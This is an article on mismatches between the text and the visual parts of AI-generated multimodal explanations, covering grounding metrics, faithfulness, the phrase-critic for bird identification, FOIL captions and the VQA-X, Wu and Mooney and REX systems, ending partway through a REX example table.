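# Mismatches between text and image in AI-generated multimodal explanations

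## What a multimodal explanation is and how its parts can disagree

A multimodal explanation is an explanation of an AI system's answer or action that combines text with something visual, such as a marked region of a photograph, a coloured overlay, a cropped detail or a generated picture. Suppose someone asks a system whether the shop in a photograph is open. The system outputs "Yes, the sign on the door reads OPEN" and draws a rectangle around a sign. If that sign is a parking notice, the explanation contains a mismatch, because the text and the rectangle cannot both be right. The text can also contradict the photograph itself, with or without a marking.

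Most research on such explanations concerns visual question answering, the task of answering, in words, a question about an image. Most current systems that do this are vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text.

### The main forms

The simplest multimodal explanation pairs a sentence with a heat map, an overlay that shows which parts of an image a model attended to or was most influenced by. In the Pointing and Justification Model, which Park and colleagues introduced in *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), one component predicts the answer, and a second uses that answer to generate both a written justification and a heat map of the evidence. The text and the heat map can each make up for a weakness in the other. For example, a heat map over a few patches of sky leaves it unclear whether the sky is cloudy, but a sentence can state it.

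Other systems link single words to single regions of the image. Some print a noun in the same colour as its region, and others put numbers in the sentence to match numbered rectangles in the image.

A more recent form comes from models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes some text, selects an operation such as cropping or zooming into a region, receives the resulting picture and continues writing. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) represents the whole process as a sequence $(T_0,V_0),(T_1,V_1),\dots,(T_t,V_t),A$, where each $T$ is a piece of text, each $V$ a zoomed-in view and $A$ the answer. A plain crop contains only pixels from the original image, so it can show the wrong place but cannot show anything false.

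Generated pictures are different because they can show anything. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that simulates an action by generating a possible future frame, and says that a physically implausible plan results in a visibly nonsensical image. That seems optimistic. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) includes a generated picture of a laser beam passing through glass without refraction, an error many viewers would miss.

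Rarer combinations exist too. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists example images with attributes, and graphs with text.

### Independent and joint explanations

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Interpretable Cross-modal Reasoning*, divide multimodal explanations into two groups. In an independent explanation, the text and the visual part separately explain the same answer; the Pointing and Justification Model is one of their examples. In a joint explanation, the parts form a single unit, as when coloured words refer to coloured regions. Xue and colleagues note that all three of the independent methods they list generate one part based on the other, so the two groups are less distinct than their names suggest.

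The first limitation listed in the survey is "modality inconsistency". When a method links the parts only weakly, the marked objects may contradict the text, which damages the system's credibility. Both examples in the survey, a marked person who is not kneeling and a marked object that is not a computer, come from REX, a joint method, even though mismatches might seem more likely in independent explanations. These examples show that joint construction does not guarantee agreement, but two are too few to show how often mismatches occur. Joint construction may simply make errors easier to spot, because a numbered rectangle picks out one object, while a blurry heat map is compatible with many sentences.

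### Kinds of mismatch

Much of the relevant vocabulary comes from research on hallucination, in which a model states something its input does not support, for example by naming an absent object. Recent definitions also cover generated images. *OmniHallu* (2026) counts an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or fails to support, whether the output is text about an image or an image made from text. It sorts hallucinations into object, attribute, relation and event types. Chen and colleagues use three levels, counting posture as an attribute and placing relations at the level of the whole scene.

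For explanations with a marking, it helps to split the object errors and put misplaced markings in a separate row. The examples below are all about one imaginary photograph of a kitchen.

| Kind of mismatch | Text | What the photograph or marking shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent object | "There is a kettle on the stove." | The stove is empty. |
| Misidentified object | "The bowl is full of limes." | The bowl is full of green tomatoes. |
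| Wrong attribute or pose | "The boy by the window is sitting." | The boy is standing. |
| Wrong relation | "The cup is on top of the book." | The cup is beside the book. |
| Right words, wrong region marked | "The cat is asleep on the chair." | The cat is asleep there, but the rectangle surrounds a cushion. |

The last row contains no false sentence, so a check of the text alone would find nothing wrong.

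Sometimes a reader needs to see the rest of the picture to tell which row applies. For example, an explanation might say "The boy is sitting" and draw a rectangle around a standing boy. If a second boy is sitting in the corner, the sentence may be true and the rectangle is around the wrong child. If there is only one boy, the rectangle is correct and the sentence gets his pose wrong. Someone who sees only the marked region cannot tell these two cases apart.

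When a model generates both the text and the picture, a contradiction between them does not show which one to correct. This differs from describing a photograph, where the text is at fault if the two disagree, and from drawing what a user asked for, where the picture can be checked against the request.

### Testing whether the marking is in the right place

Grounding means linking a word or phrase to the region of an image that it refers to. The region is usually marked with a bounding box, a rectangle that shows where an object is. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) report in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* that many current models write the box out as text, in digits such as 142, 67, 298, 134. Older designs mostly chose from candidate boxes supplied by a separate object detector, which can lead a model to pair the right words with the wrong region. Xue and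 colleagues point out that the detector has no information about the question, so it may never have boxed the object that matters.

To score a box $A$, researchers compare it with a reference box $B$, usually one that a person drew. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

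Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose two boxes measure 100 by 100 units and one is shifted sideways by 50. They share a strip of 50 by 100, or 5,000 square units, and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000. The IoU is 5,000/15,000, or about 0.33. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 0.5 as the usual threshold, so a box that covers half of its target can still fail. For a sideways shift of $d$ units, the score is $(100-d)/(100+d)$, which drops below 0.5 once $d$ exceeds a third of the width.

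A failing score doesn't always mean there is a mismatch, since a badly fitted box may still surround the right dog. A mismatch can also get a passing score. If two children of the same size stand so close that their boxes overlap by more than two thirds, a box around the wrong child still passes.

People also judge boxes differently from IoU. In *Humans Disagree with the IoU for Measuring Object Detector Localization Error*, Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022) ran four user studies in which more than 70 participants compared or judged boxes with equal IoU. Participants generally preferred a box that was too large over one that was too small, though at an IoU of 0.9 many had no preference. For objects with a distinct front and back, they preferred the box that covered the front.

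Heat maps have no edges, so they need another test. In the "pointing game", a heat map passes if its strongest point falls inside the reference box.

None of these measures shows whether a sentence is true, so researchers use human raters or a judge model, a second AI model that scores the output of the first. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) had judge models split chains of thought into steps, separate the steps that describe the image from those that draw inferences, and rate whether each descriptive step was true of the image. They compared the judges' ratings with those of two people on 300 samples. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.93 for separating the two kinds of step and 0.69 for rating truth. These judges are also vision-language models, so they can make the same kinds of error they are meant to detect.

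### Agreement, accuracy and faithfulness

The text and visual part of an explanation agree if they are compatible with each other. The explanation is accurate if what it conveys is true of the image or scene, and faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. An explanation can easily have one of these properties but lack another.

A system might be shown a photograph of a dog lying on a lawn, with a garden hose running through the grass past its collar, and asked whether the dog is tied up. It might answer "Yes, the dog is on a leash" and draw a box labelled "leash" around the hose. The text and the box would agree with each other, but both would be wrong.

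Now someone asks what the dog is lying on. The system answers "Grass" and draws a box around the lawn. This time the parts agree and both are correct. But dogs in photographs often lie on grass, so the model may have produced the answer from the question alone, then placed the box to fit the word. This can be tested by painting over the lawn and asking again. If the answer is still "Grass", it did not depend on the lawn.

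The second case is plausible. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without supplying the images. Across 20 categories of question, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy with no image at all. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes similar behaviour with blank images and unrelated scans. These experiments show that a model can give a true answer with a convincing visual description without the image, but they don't show that models disregard an image when they have one, and accuracy did rise when Asadi and colleagues supplied it.

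Jacovi and Goldberg give the standard account of faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. One test they discuss is erasure, which removes the parts of the input that the explanation presents as important and checks whether the answer changes. They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) applies the distinction to tasks with images and text, where even a correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in another way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that every available test is indirect,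 because nobody can observe the decision process itself.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered to the model. A labelled box, by contrast, is usually a claim about the scene. So if the sentence "The dog is lying on grass" appears beside a heat map centred on the hose, the heat map may be the faithful part, because the model may have relied on the hose. Editing the heat map to match the sentence would improve agreement but hide any such reliance.

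Heat maps can mislead as well. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One method highlights the lungs and another highlights the word "cough". Both look medically sensible, yet the model may have relied on the notes alone. Agarwal adds that heat maps of attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input, do not show what caused an answer. Masking a region with high attention can leave the prediction unchanged.

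*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' answers depend on the pictures they request while reasoning, such as crops and highlighted objects. On 1,200 problems, three of four models did worse with these pictures than with written reasoning alone, and the fourth gained 0.3 percentage points. When the researchers returned natural-looking but wrong pictures instead, overall accuracy fell by a further 0.9 to 4.5 points, and by more than 10 points on average in 3D scenes. The answers therefore depended on the pictures to some extent, even where the pictures did not help.

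Many authors in this literature use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy. Chen and colleagues use "faithfulness hallucination" for an output that conflicts with the input or with earlier output, and Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" for whether a step is true of the image, so neither term concerns how the model reached its answer.

### Why the text can depart from the image

A typical vision-language model divides an image into small patches, converts each into a list of numbers, and passes these to a language model together with the question. The language model then produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Both the patches and the patterns in the model's training text influence which continuations are likely. If a photograph shows an unripe banana, the model may still write "yellow" after "The banana is", because that continuation is common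 in its training text and nothing in the procedure forces the model to check the word against the patches first.

Uppaal and colleagues call this language dominance and say it is the most common cause of hallucination in these models. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit review research indicating that the image's influence also weakens as the text grows longer, which is a problem for long explanations.

An early error in a model's reasoning can carry through to its answer. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false sentence about the image at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. In one example, the model correctly gave the colour of a black cap without the false sentence, but answered "red" with it. Ten models with publicly available weights still reached the right answer on about 50% of questions about natural photographs, counting only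 questions that each model could otherwise answer. With a harmless sentence in the same position, accuracy was 94%. When a written description replaced the photograph, recovery from the false sentence rose to 86%, so the difficulty lay largely in checking text against an image.

Recovery rates varied widely around the average, from 16% for the weakest model to 84% for the strongest, and were higher on charts and rendered mathematics. Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, the figures measure how often an error survives once it is in the text, not how often errors arise.

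Poor visual recognition does not explain the result. Recovery was only 47.5% even on photographs where a model's unaided answer had a probability above 0.99. Models that adopted the false sentence also kept attending to the object it described. An attention heat map could therefore highlight the black cap while the text beside it calls the cap red.

Training models to mark regions is a possible remedy, since placing a box requires a model to specify a location. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite work suggesting that this training helps, but also later studies that found no causal link between it and fewer hallucinated objects.

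## Bird identification: sentences that name features the photograph does not show

A program that identifies birds can explain its answer, for example by saying that a bird is a cardinal because it has "a red beak and a black face". Hendricks, Hu and colleagues pointed out in *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) that such a sentence may describe the typical cardinal, including features that the bird in the photograph doesn't have. They built a checker called the phrase-critic to catch these errors. The sentences it checked came from an earlier system, presented by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues in *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016).

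### Why the sentences describe the typical bird

The 2016 system learned from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, and from sentences that people had written about each photograph. Hendricks and colleagues wanted its output to be image-relevant (true of the particular photograph) and class-discriminative (naming features that set the species apart). "A large bird with a white neck and a black back" fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross. Adding the grebe's red eye rules out the albatross.

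The aims of identifying the species and describing the photograph accurately conflict when a bird lacks a typical feature. Many downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head, but some don't. Mentioning the spot always helps identify the species, but the description is false when the bird in the photograph doesn't have one.

The training procedure rewarded both aims. The system generates a sentence word by word from the photograph $I$ and the predicted species $C$. In simplified form, training maximises

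$$\log p(w\mid I,C)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[p(C\mid \tilde w)\big]$$

The first term is high when the system assigns a high probability to $w$, the sentence a person wrote about the photograph. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is a reward for the system's own sentences $\tilde w$. A separate classifier reads each sentence without the photograph, and the reward is the probability it gives to the correct species. A mention of the red spot therefore earns the same reward whether or not the woodpecker in the photograph has one.

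The species label also influences the words directly. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the system a photograph of a cliff swallow with the wrong label, "painted bunting", it described a red belly and a blue head. When they gave it a Baltimore oriole with the same wrong label, it described a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat. The red and yellow are close to the oriole's real orange, so the photograph still had some influence.

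A sentence that names a species' typical features usually fits the photograph, because most birds look like their species. One comparison model received only the species name, so it produced the same sentence for every bird of that species. Another received only the photograph. The species-only model scored slightly higher, at 43.8 against 42.0, on CIDEr, which measures how closely a sentence's wording overlaps with what people wrote about the same photograph. The full system scored 56.7. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the species-only sentences above the photograph-only ones when asked which best explained the classification. Average scores like these can hide the mismatches, which are most likely when a bird is unusual, partly hidden or misidentified.

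### How the phrase-critic works

The 2018 method keeps the old sentence generator and adds a way to choose among its sentences:

1. The generator produces 100 sentences for the photograph by random sampling.
2. A rule-based program cuts each sentence into attribute phrases. It looks for adjectives followed by a noun ("red beak") or a noun followed by a verb and an adjective ("feathers are speckled").
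3. A grounding model finds a box for each phrase and gives the match a score. This model had learned from Visual Genome, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled regions, and had no special training on birds.
4. The phrase-critic, a small neural network, takes all of a sentence's phrases, the visual features of their boxes and the matching scores, and computes one relevance score for the sentence.
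5. The program discards sentences with a total log-probability of −5 or less under the generator, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%. It keeps the remaining sentence with the highest relevance score.

The last step includes a fluency filter because a sentence can be entirely true but clumsy. Without the filter, a sentence that mentions the same long neck twice would score well, since both phrases match the photograph.

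Grounding scores aren't comparable between body parts, so averaging them is a poor substitute for the critic. A correct "yellow belly" can score much lower than a correct "yellow eye" because a belly has less definite edges. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, add that every phrase tends to score lower when something blocks the view of the bird. The critic therefore has to learn what counts as a good score for each phrase.

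It learns from pairs of sentences about the same photograph, one true and one false. If $S^{+}$ is the critic's score for the true sentence and $S^{-}$ its score for the false one, the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\max(0,\;S^{-}-S^{+}+1)$$

The loss is zero once the true sentence leads by at least 1. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the lead is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4, so training pushes the scores further apart. The 2017 abstract gives a trained critic's scores for a photograph of a Brewer's blackbird. A sentence about a black bird with a white eye and a long, pointed black beak scored 1.46, while one about a shiny blue bird with a yellow eye scored −2.88.

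Hendricks and colleagues made ten false sentences per photograph by changing an attribute in a true sentence and keeping the rest the same. "Red head" might become "black head", or "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak", so the critic has to respond to a single detail to tell the two versions apart. They chose this method because a sentence borrowed from another photograph is often too easy to reject, as when a description of a crow appears beside a cardinal, and may be true if the two birds are similar.

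Changing the colour in a phrase but keeping the body part usually makes the phrase false, since a red head is rarely also black. Keeping the colour but changing the body part is riskier. A bird with a yellow belly can also have a yellow beak, and the critic is then trained to reject a true phrase.

### Results on 2,000 photographs

Hendricks and colleagues chose 2,000 test photographs at random and asked crowd workers whether each phrase in the selected sentences matched what they could see. Three workers judged each case, and at least two had to agree.

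| Way of choosing the sentence | Correct phrases | Fully correct sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable sentence | 76.64% | 52.10% |
| Highest average grounding score | 76.32% | 49.85% |
| Phrase-critic | 77.96% | 61.97% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The running text gives lower percentages of fully correct sentences (51.49%, 47.74% and 59.67%), with no explanation for the difference. The methods rank the same either way. Choosing by raw grounding scores was no better than choosing the most probable sentence, which supports the decision to train a critic. Even with the critic, 38% of the sentences contained at least one wrong phrase.

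The gap between the two columns arises mostly because a single wrong phrase makes the whole sentence wrong. If each phrase is correct with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a sentence with $n$ phrases is fully correct with probability $p^n$. A system that gets 95% of its phrases right would produce a fully correct five-phrase sentence only 77% of the time. At 76.64% per phrase, the figure is 58.7% for two phrases and 45.0% for three, and the observed 52.10% falls between them.

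The same calculation doesn't explain the critic's improvement. Going from 76.64% to 77.96% per phrase should add only about two percentage points to the share of correct sentences, but that share rose by almost ten. One likely reason is that the remaining errors fell in fewer sentences. Suppose ten sentences have three phrases each, and six of the thirty phrases are wrong, so phrase accuracy is 80%. Four sentences are fully correct if the errors fall in six different sentences, but eight are if the errors fall in only two. Hendricks and colleagues similarly suggest that the critic does better on whole sentences because its training compares whole sentences.

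Shorter sentences could also produce this pattern, because they offer fewer chances to be wrong. That seems less likely here, because the baseline already favours short sentences. It picks the sentence with the highest total probability, which falls with every added word.

The gain per phrase is small enough that it could be due to chance. A pilot in the 2017 abstract looked more promising, with 85% of attributes correct compared with 79%, but it used only 100 photographs.

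The critic can also choose a wrong sentence. In one photograph, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the selected sentence gave it a red beak, although the box was correctly placed around the beak. In other cases, only the box was wrong. One box missed the red feet that the sentence mentioned. Another, for the long white neck of a bird clinging upright to a tree trunk, had the wrong orientation. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the orientation was wrong because most birds in the photographs perch horizontally on branches.

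A description can be impossible even when its box is well placed. When sentences were selected by grounding scores alone, one gave a bird both "a white eye and a red eye", with an accurate box around the eye. CUB marks points on body parts but has no reference boxes for them, so Hendricks and colleagues checked whether the points fell inside the predicted boxes. For the sentences the critic selected, the points fell inside 95.88% of the time for beaks but only 56.72% for eyes. The test is lenient, because a box around the entire bird would pass.

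The critic can also be used to explain why a bird is not some other species. The program takes features from a similar-looking bird of the other species, finds the one that scores lowest on the photograph, and negates it. For example, it explained that a crested auklet isn't a red-faced cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill. Such an explanation depends on a low score meaning that the feature is absent. Hendricks and colleagues show several convincing examples but give no error rate.

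### Captions with one planted error

Hendricks and colleagues also tested the critic on captions of everyday scenes. For this test, which comes from *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) took captions that people had written and replaced one noun with a related but wrong one, such as "bird" with "dog" or "bicycle" with "motorcycle". They replaced a noun only if at least two people had used it for that photograph, and the new noun had to name something missing from the photograph's list of labelled objects. For each photograph, they kept the false caption that an existing captioning model scored as most plausible.

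To detect whether a caption contains an error, Hendricks and colleagues retrained the critic to classify captions as true or false. To find the wrong word, they removed one word at a time and picked the one whose removal raised the score most. To correct it, they tried the possible replacements and kept the one with the highest score.

| Task | Chance | Best earlier model | Phrase-critic | People |
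| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the error | 50.00% | 64.14% | 87.00% | 92.89% |
| Find the wrong word | 23.25% | 38.79% | 73.72% | 97.00% |
| Correct the word | 1.38% | 22.16% | 49.60% | not tested |

The chance level and the earlier model's score for finding the word are calculated with only nouns as candidates. The human figures come from majority votes on a sample of 984 captions, and the 97.00% covers only false captions that people had already recognised as false.

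The critic's lead over earlier models is large, but the detection result is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the errors can be detected from the words alone. Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, trained a simple classifier on the captions' words, without the photographs. It detected errors with 89.33% accuracy, slightly better than the phrase-critic. One of the false captions describes a "person on ball on sidewalk", which sounds odd even without the picture. In 96.56% of cases, the planted wrong word influenced the classifier most.

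Shekhar and colleagues had reported only 55.62% for their own text-only model and concluded that the captions contained few clues. Madhyastha and colleagues say that Shekhar and colleagues later acknowledged the bias. The phrase-critic receives the phrases as well as the boxes, so it could have used the same clues, and its 87.00% doesn't show that it was checking captions against photographs. The clues might also help a model find the wrong word, but it is unclear whether they help it correct the word, because Madhyastha and colleagues tested only detection.

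### A box around a backpack that isn't there

One photograph in the test shows an older man in a green sports coat with a flower and a blue tie. The false caption replaces the tie with a "blue backpack". The photograph shows no backpack, but the grounding model still drew a box for one, close to the man's shoulder. In another photograph's false caption, a suitcase replaces an umbrella, and the model drew the box for the suitcase at an arbitrary spot near the edge.

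The model collects candidate boxes, compares the phrase with each one and returns the best match. It always returns a box, even if every match is poor. A box is therefore no evidence that the object is in the photograph, although many people in a survey by Hendricks and colleagues found explanations with boxes more informative.

The critic gave the backpack caption 0.22 and the correct one 0.98. For the suitcase and the umbrella, the scores were 0.06 and 0.99. A reader who sees the box without the score gets no warning that the caption may be wrong.

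Newer models that write box coordinates as text could write "none" instead, but their training gives them little reason to. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the object is present in every training example, a random box will sometimes overlap it and earn credit, while "none" is always wrong. On descriptions that matched nothing in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, returned no box only 5.3% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the newer Qwen3-VL-4B.

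Teaching a model to decline can make it decline too often. When Yang and colleagues gave the older model ordinary fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, half of them with no matching object, it correctly declined 95.4% of the time, but its accuracy on objects that were present fell from 73.6% to 30.1%. Their method penalises a model more for answering "none" when the object is there than for drawing a bad box. With this method, the model correctly declined 61.1% of the time when the object was absent and kept 69.6% accuracy on objects that were present.

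Descriptions with small errors are especially difficult for models. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 201 descriptions that were wrong in some detail. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, most models never declined to draw a box, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly declined in 7.0% of cases. Reasoning helped somewhat, but it could also produce an excuse for drawing the box. One description mentioned a child in a long-sleeved shirt and black trousers, but the only similar child wore short sleeves and blue shorts. In one attempt, the model's reasoning listed both differences and included the possibility that the description was wrong, but the model still drew a box around the child.

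### Species knowledge in newer models

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models on the same CUB photographs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.574 on questions about features such as wing colour, but only 0.341 on questions about which parts of the bird were visible. A model that cannot tell which parts are visible may well describe a hidden one, such as a red eye on a bird whose head is turned away.

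Rayeed and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise a cardinal and answer that its wing is red because cardinals are red. They did not test this, but their results show that naming a species and finding its parts are separate skills. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came second at naming birds and twelfth at locating body parts. Molmo 2-8B was the best at identifying marked parts and fifteenth at naming birds.

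False features can also come from misleading signals in the image. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked three models yes-or-no questions about colours, materials and states that objects did not have, such as whether a denim jacket was leather. They also asked each question with a plain grey image to measure the model's tendency to answer "yes" without visual information. This tendency correlated only weakly with the model's false answers (0.07 to 0.18), while the tendency measured with the real image correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.84). Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading visual signals matter more than language habits.

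The higher figures are less informative than they seem, because the lean with the real image determines the answer. The low figures are better evidence, though less so for colour, which many of the bird sentences describe. Colour words with a stronger lean towards "yes" on the grey image tended to produce more false answers, with a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.03 for materials.

The bird descriptions contain both kinds of error. The red wrongly attributed to one bird's beak was the color of the fruit in the photograph. The red belly attributed to the cliff swallow came from the label "painted bunting". Zhang and colleagues could not have measured the label's influence because their questions contained no such label.

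## Visual question answering: tying the words of an explanation to regions of the image

A question about a photograph can concern any object in it, so an explanation of the answer must make clear which objects it refers to. Early systems used a heat map beside the sentence for this. Later ones linked individual words to regions of the image, which makes an explanation easier to check, but a word can be linked to the wrong object.

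### A sentence beside a heat map

Few written explanations of answers existed in 2018, so Park and colleagues collected their own to train the Pointing and Justification Model. *Multimodal Explanations* describes two datasets. VQA-X contains 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about 28,180 photographs. Answers to questions such as "What is the color of the banana?" are hard to explain, so the researchers favoured questions that a person would need to be at least nine to answer. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. ACT-X contains 54,090 explanations of what someone in a photograph is doing. Annotators had to write at least ten words without naming the activity.

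For some of the photographs reserved for testing, people also marked the regions that best justified the answer. The training photographs had no such marks, so the model had to learn where to point from the written explanations alone. It works as follows:

1. An answering component predicts the answer.
2. An explaining component combines the question, the answer and the photograph, and gives each cell of a 14 × 14 grid a weight. These weights form the heat map.
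3. The explaining component averages the visual features of the cells, using the weights.
4. A language component generates the sentence from this average, the question and the answer.

The sentence therefore depends on the heat map only through a single average. If the cells with an apple and the cells with a pear both have high weights, the average contains features of both fruits but little information about where each one is. In addition, no word in the sentence is tied to a particular cell.

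Heat maps from the explaining component matched the human marks better than the answering component's attention. Park and colleagues ranked the cells of each map by weight and compared the order with the human marks, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The explaining component scored 0.34 on VQA-X and 0.39 on ACT-X, against 0.22 and 0.01 for the answering component. On a second measure, the answering component's attention on ACT-X was further from the human marks than a map spread evenly over the photograph.

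Park and colleagues conclude that learning to write explanations improves a model's pointing to image regions. Judging by the same figures, though, the heat map shown to readers on ACT-X seems to cover rather different places from the attention that produced the answer. Even a well-placed heat map can therefore reveal little about how the model chose its answer.

Because the explanation starts from the predicted answer, it also tends to support wrong answers. In one photograph, the model wrongly predicted "vacuuming". The heat map centred on an object that resembled a vacuum cleaner, and the sentence also justified "vacuuming", so the text and heat map agreed with each other but were wrong about the scene. Such explanations still helped people guess whether the model had answered correctly.

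A true sentence can still fail to explain an answer. When asked whether a surfer was leaning forward, the model gave the explanation "because he is riding a wave", which was less informative than its heat map. Judges compared the model's sentences for correctly answered questions with human explanations and rated 45.1% of them on VQA-X and 38.2% on ACT-X as equally good or better. Without the heat map step, the figures were 40.1% and 21.4%.

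### Making both parts depend on the same objects

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, objected that such explanations justify an answer after the fact. They wanted the explanatory sentence to mention the objects that had influenced the answer.

Their system divides the photograph into at most 80 outlined objects. An answering component gives each object an attention weight, and an explaining component receives the objects' features with those weights applied. For each word it generates, the explaining component estimates how much the word depends on the image rather than on sentence structure. If a noun depends mainly on the image, the system finds the object with the most attention at that moment and, if the attention is strong enough, gives the noun and the object the same colour. In the paper's main example, the answer "Surfing" comes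 with the sentence "Because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard" and matching colours in the picture.

Human explanations are imperfect training material for such a system. A person might explain "surfing" by describing the waves, while the model's answer depended on the surfer. Wu and Mooney removed explanations like this with the help of Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to an output. It calculates how strongly the output would respond to small changes in that part's features. They computed one list of contributions for the answer, $g_{\text{ans}}$, and one for the explanation, $g_{\text{exp}}$, and compared the two:

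$$S_f=\frac{g_{\text{ans}}\cdot g_{\text{exp}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ans}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{exp}}\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if both lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no object in common. Suppose a surfer, a wave and a surfboard contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4 to the answer, but 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 to the explanation. The score is then about 0.26, which is below Wu and Mooney's threshold of 0.3, so they would discard this explanation.

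By the last round of training, about 30% of the human explanations relied on different objects than the model's answer did. Wu and Mooney suggest that the explanation may not fit the model's reasoning, or that the explaining component may not have learned which objects the words refer to. Only the first is a fault in the explanation. Wu and Mooney also discarded every explanation for which the model had answered wrongly, which left about 15,000 of the original 29,000.

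The average Grad-CAM score was 0.38 after training on 15,000 random explanations and 0.45 after training on the filtered ones. It rose to 0.56 when the training also rewarded a high score directly. That last increase is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the training optimised the same score that Wu and Mooney measured.

Their other measure uses LIME, which explains a single answer by hiding random parts of the input and recording how the answer changes. Wu and Mooney created 256 variants of each example, hiding each object with a probability of 0.4. LIME then fitted a weighted sum to the results, in which an object with a large weight $w_i$ had a strong influence on the answer. They compared these objects with the set $\mathcal{L}$ of objects that had a coloured word in the explanation:

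$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i |w_i|\,\max_{j\in\mathcal{L}}\cos(v_i,v_j)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Here $v_i$ stands for the visual features of object $i$. The formula pairs each influential object with the coloured object that looks most like it. When LIME could select two objects, the score was 0.60 with random explanations, 0.65 with filtered ones and 0.71 with the extra reward. The LIME result is better evidence than the Grad-CAM result, since the training did not optimise the LIME score.

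However, a sentence that points to the wrong surfer can still score well, because two surfers look alike. Dividing by the total weight also removes information about how much the objects mattered. Weights of 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same score as 0.02 and 0.01, although in the second case the answer hardly depended on either object.

Neither measure tests whether the sentence is true or whether a colour connects a word to the right thing. To check this, Wu and Mooney asked crowd workers to rate explanations of 1,000 correctly answered questions. About 70% of the ratings of the match between words and regions were positive, and the rest were neutral or negative. That remainder is a rough upper limit on visible mismatches in this sample, since some of those ratings probably reflect a sloppy outline around the right object. Mismatches might be more common in explanations of wrong answers. On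 average, only 1.6 words per explanation had a colour, so most of each sentence had no marked region to check it against.

### The apple and the pear

In *REX*, Chen and Zhao (2022) criticised the looser combinations of text and heat map with an example. A sentence that puts an apple above a pear means the opposite of one that puts the pear above the apple, yet both could come with the same heat map, because the map highlights both fruits without specifying their relation.

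Colouring words to match regions of the image helps a little. If "apple" matches a red region and "pear" a green one, a reader can look at the picture and see which fruit is on top. But the colours would be the same whether the explanation said the apple was on top of the pear or the pear was on top of the apple, so correct links between words and objects do not guarantee that the stated relation is true.

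Chen and Zhao concluded that a system should generate the words and their regions together. They use the name REX, short for "reasoning-aware and grounded explanation", for both a new kind of explanation and a model that produces it.

### How REX derives its explanations

The training explanations come from GQA, a dataset of questions that a program generated from scene graphs. A scene graph lists the objects in a photograph, their attributes and the relations between them. Because a program generated the questions, each comes with the steps needed to answer it. Chen and Zhao grouped GQA's 127 kinds of step into 12 operations, such as *select* (find an object of a given type), *relate* (connect two objects) and *verify* (check an attribute).

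One of their examples is the question "Is the plate on the table both dirty and silver?" A program goes through the steps and fills in a template at each one. If the plate is region #1 and the table is region #2, the explanation develops roughly like this:

| Operation | Explanation so far |
| --- | --- |
| Select the table | #2 |
| Relate the plate to it | #1 on #2 |
| Verify "dirty" | #1 on #2 is dirty |
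| Verify "silver" | #1 on #2 is not silver |
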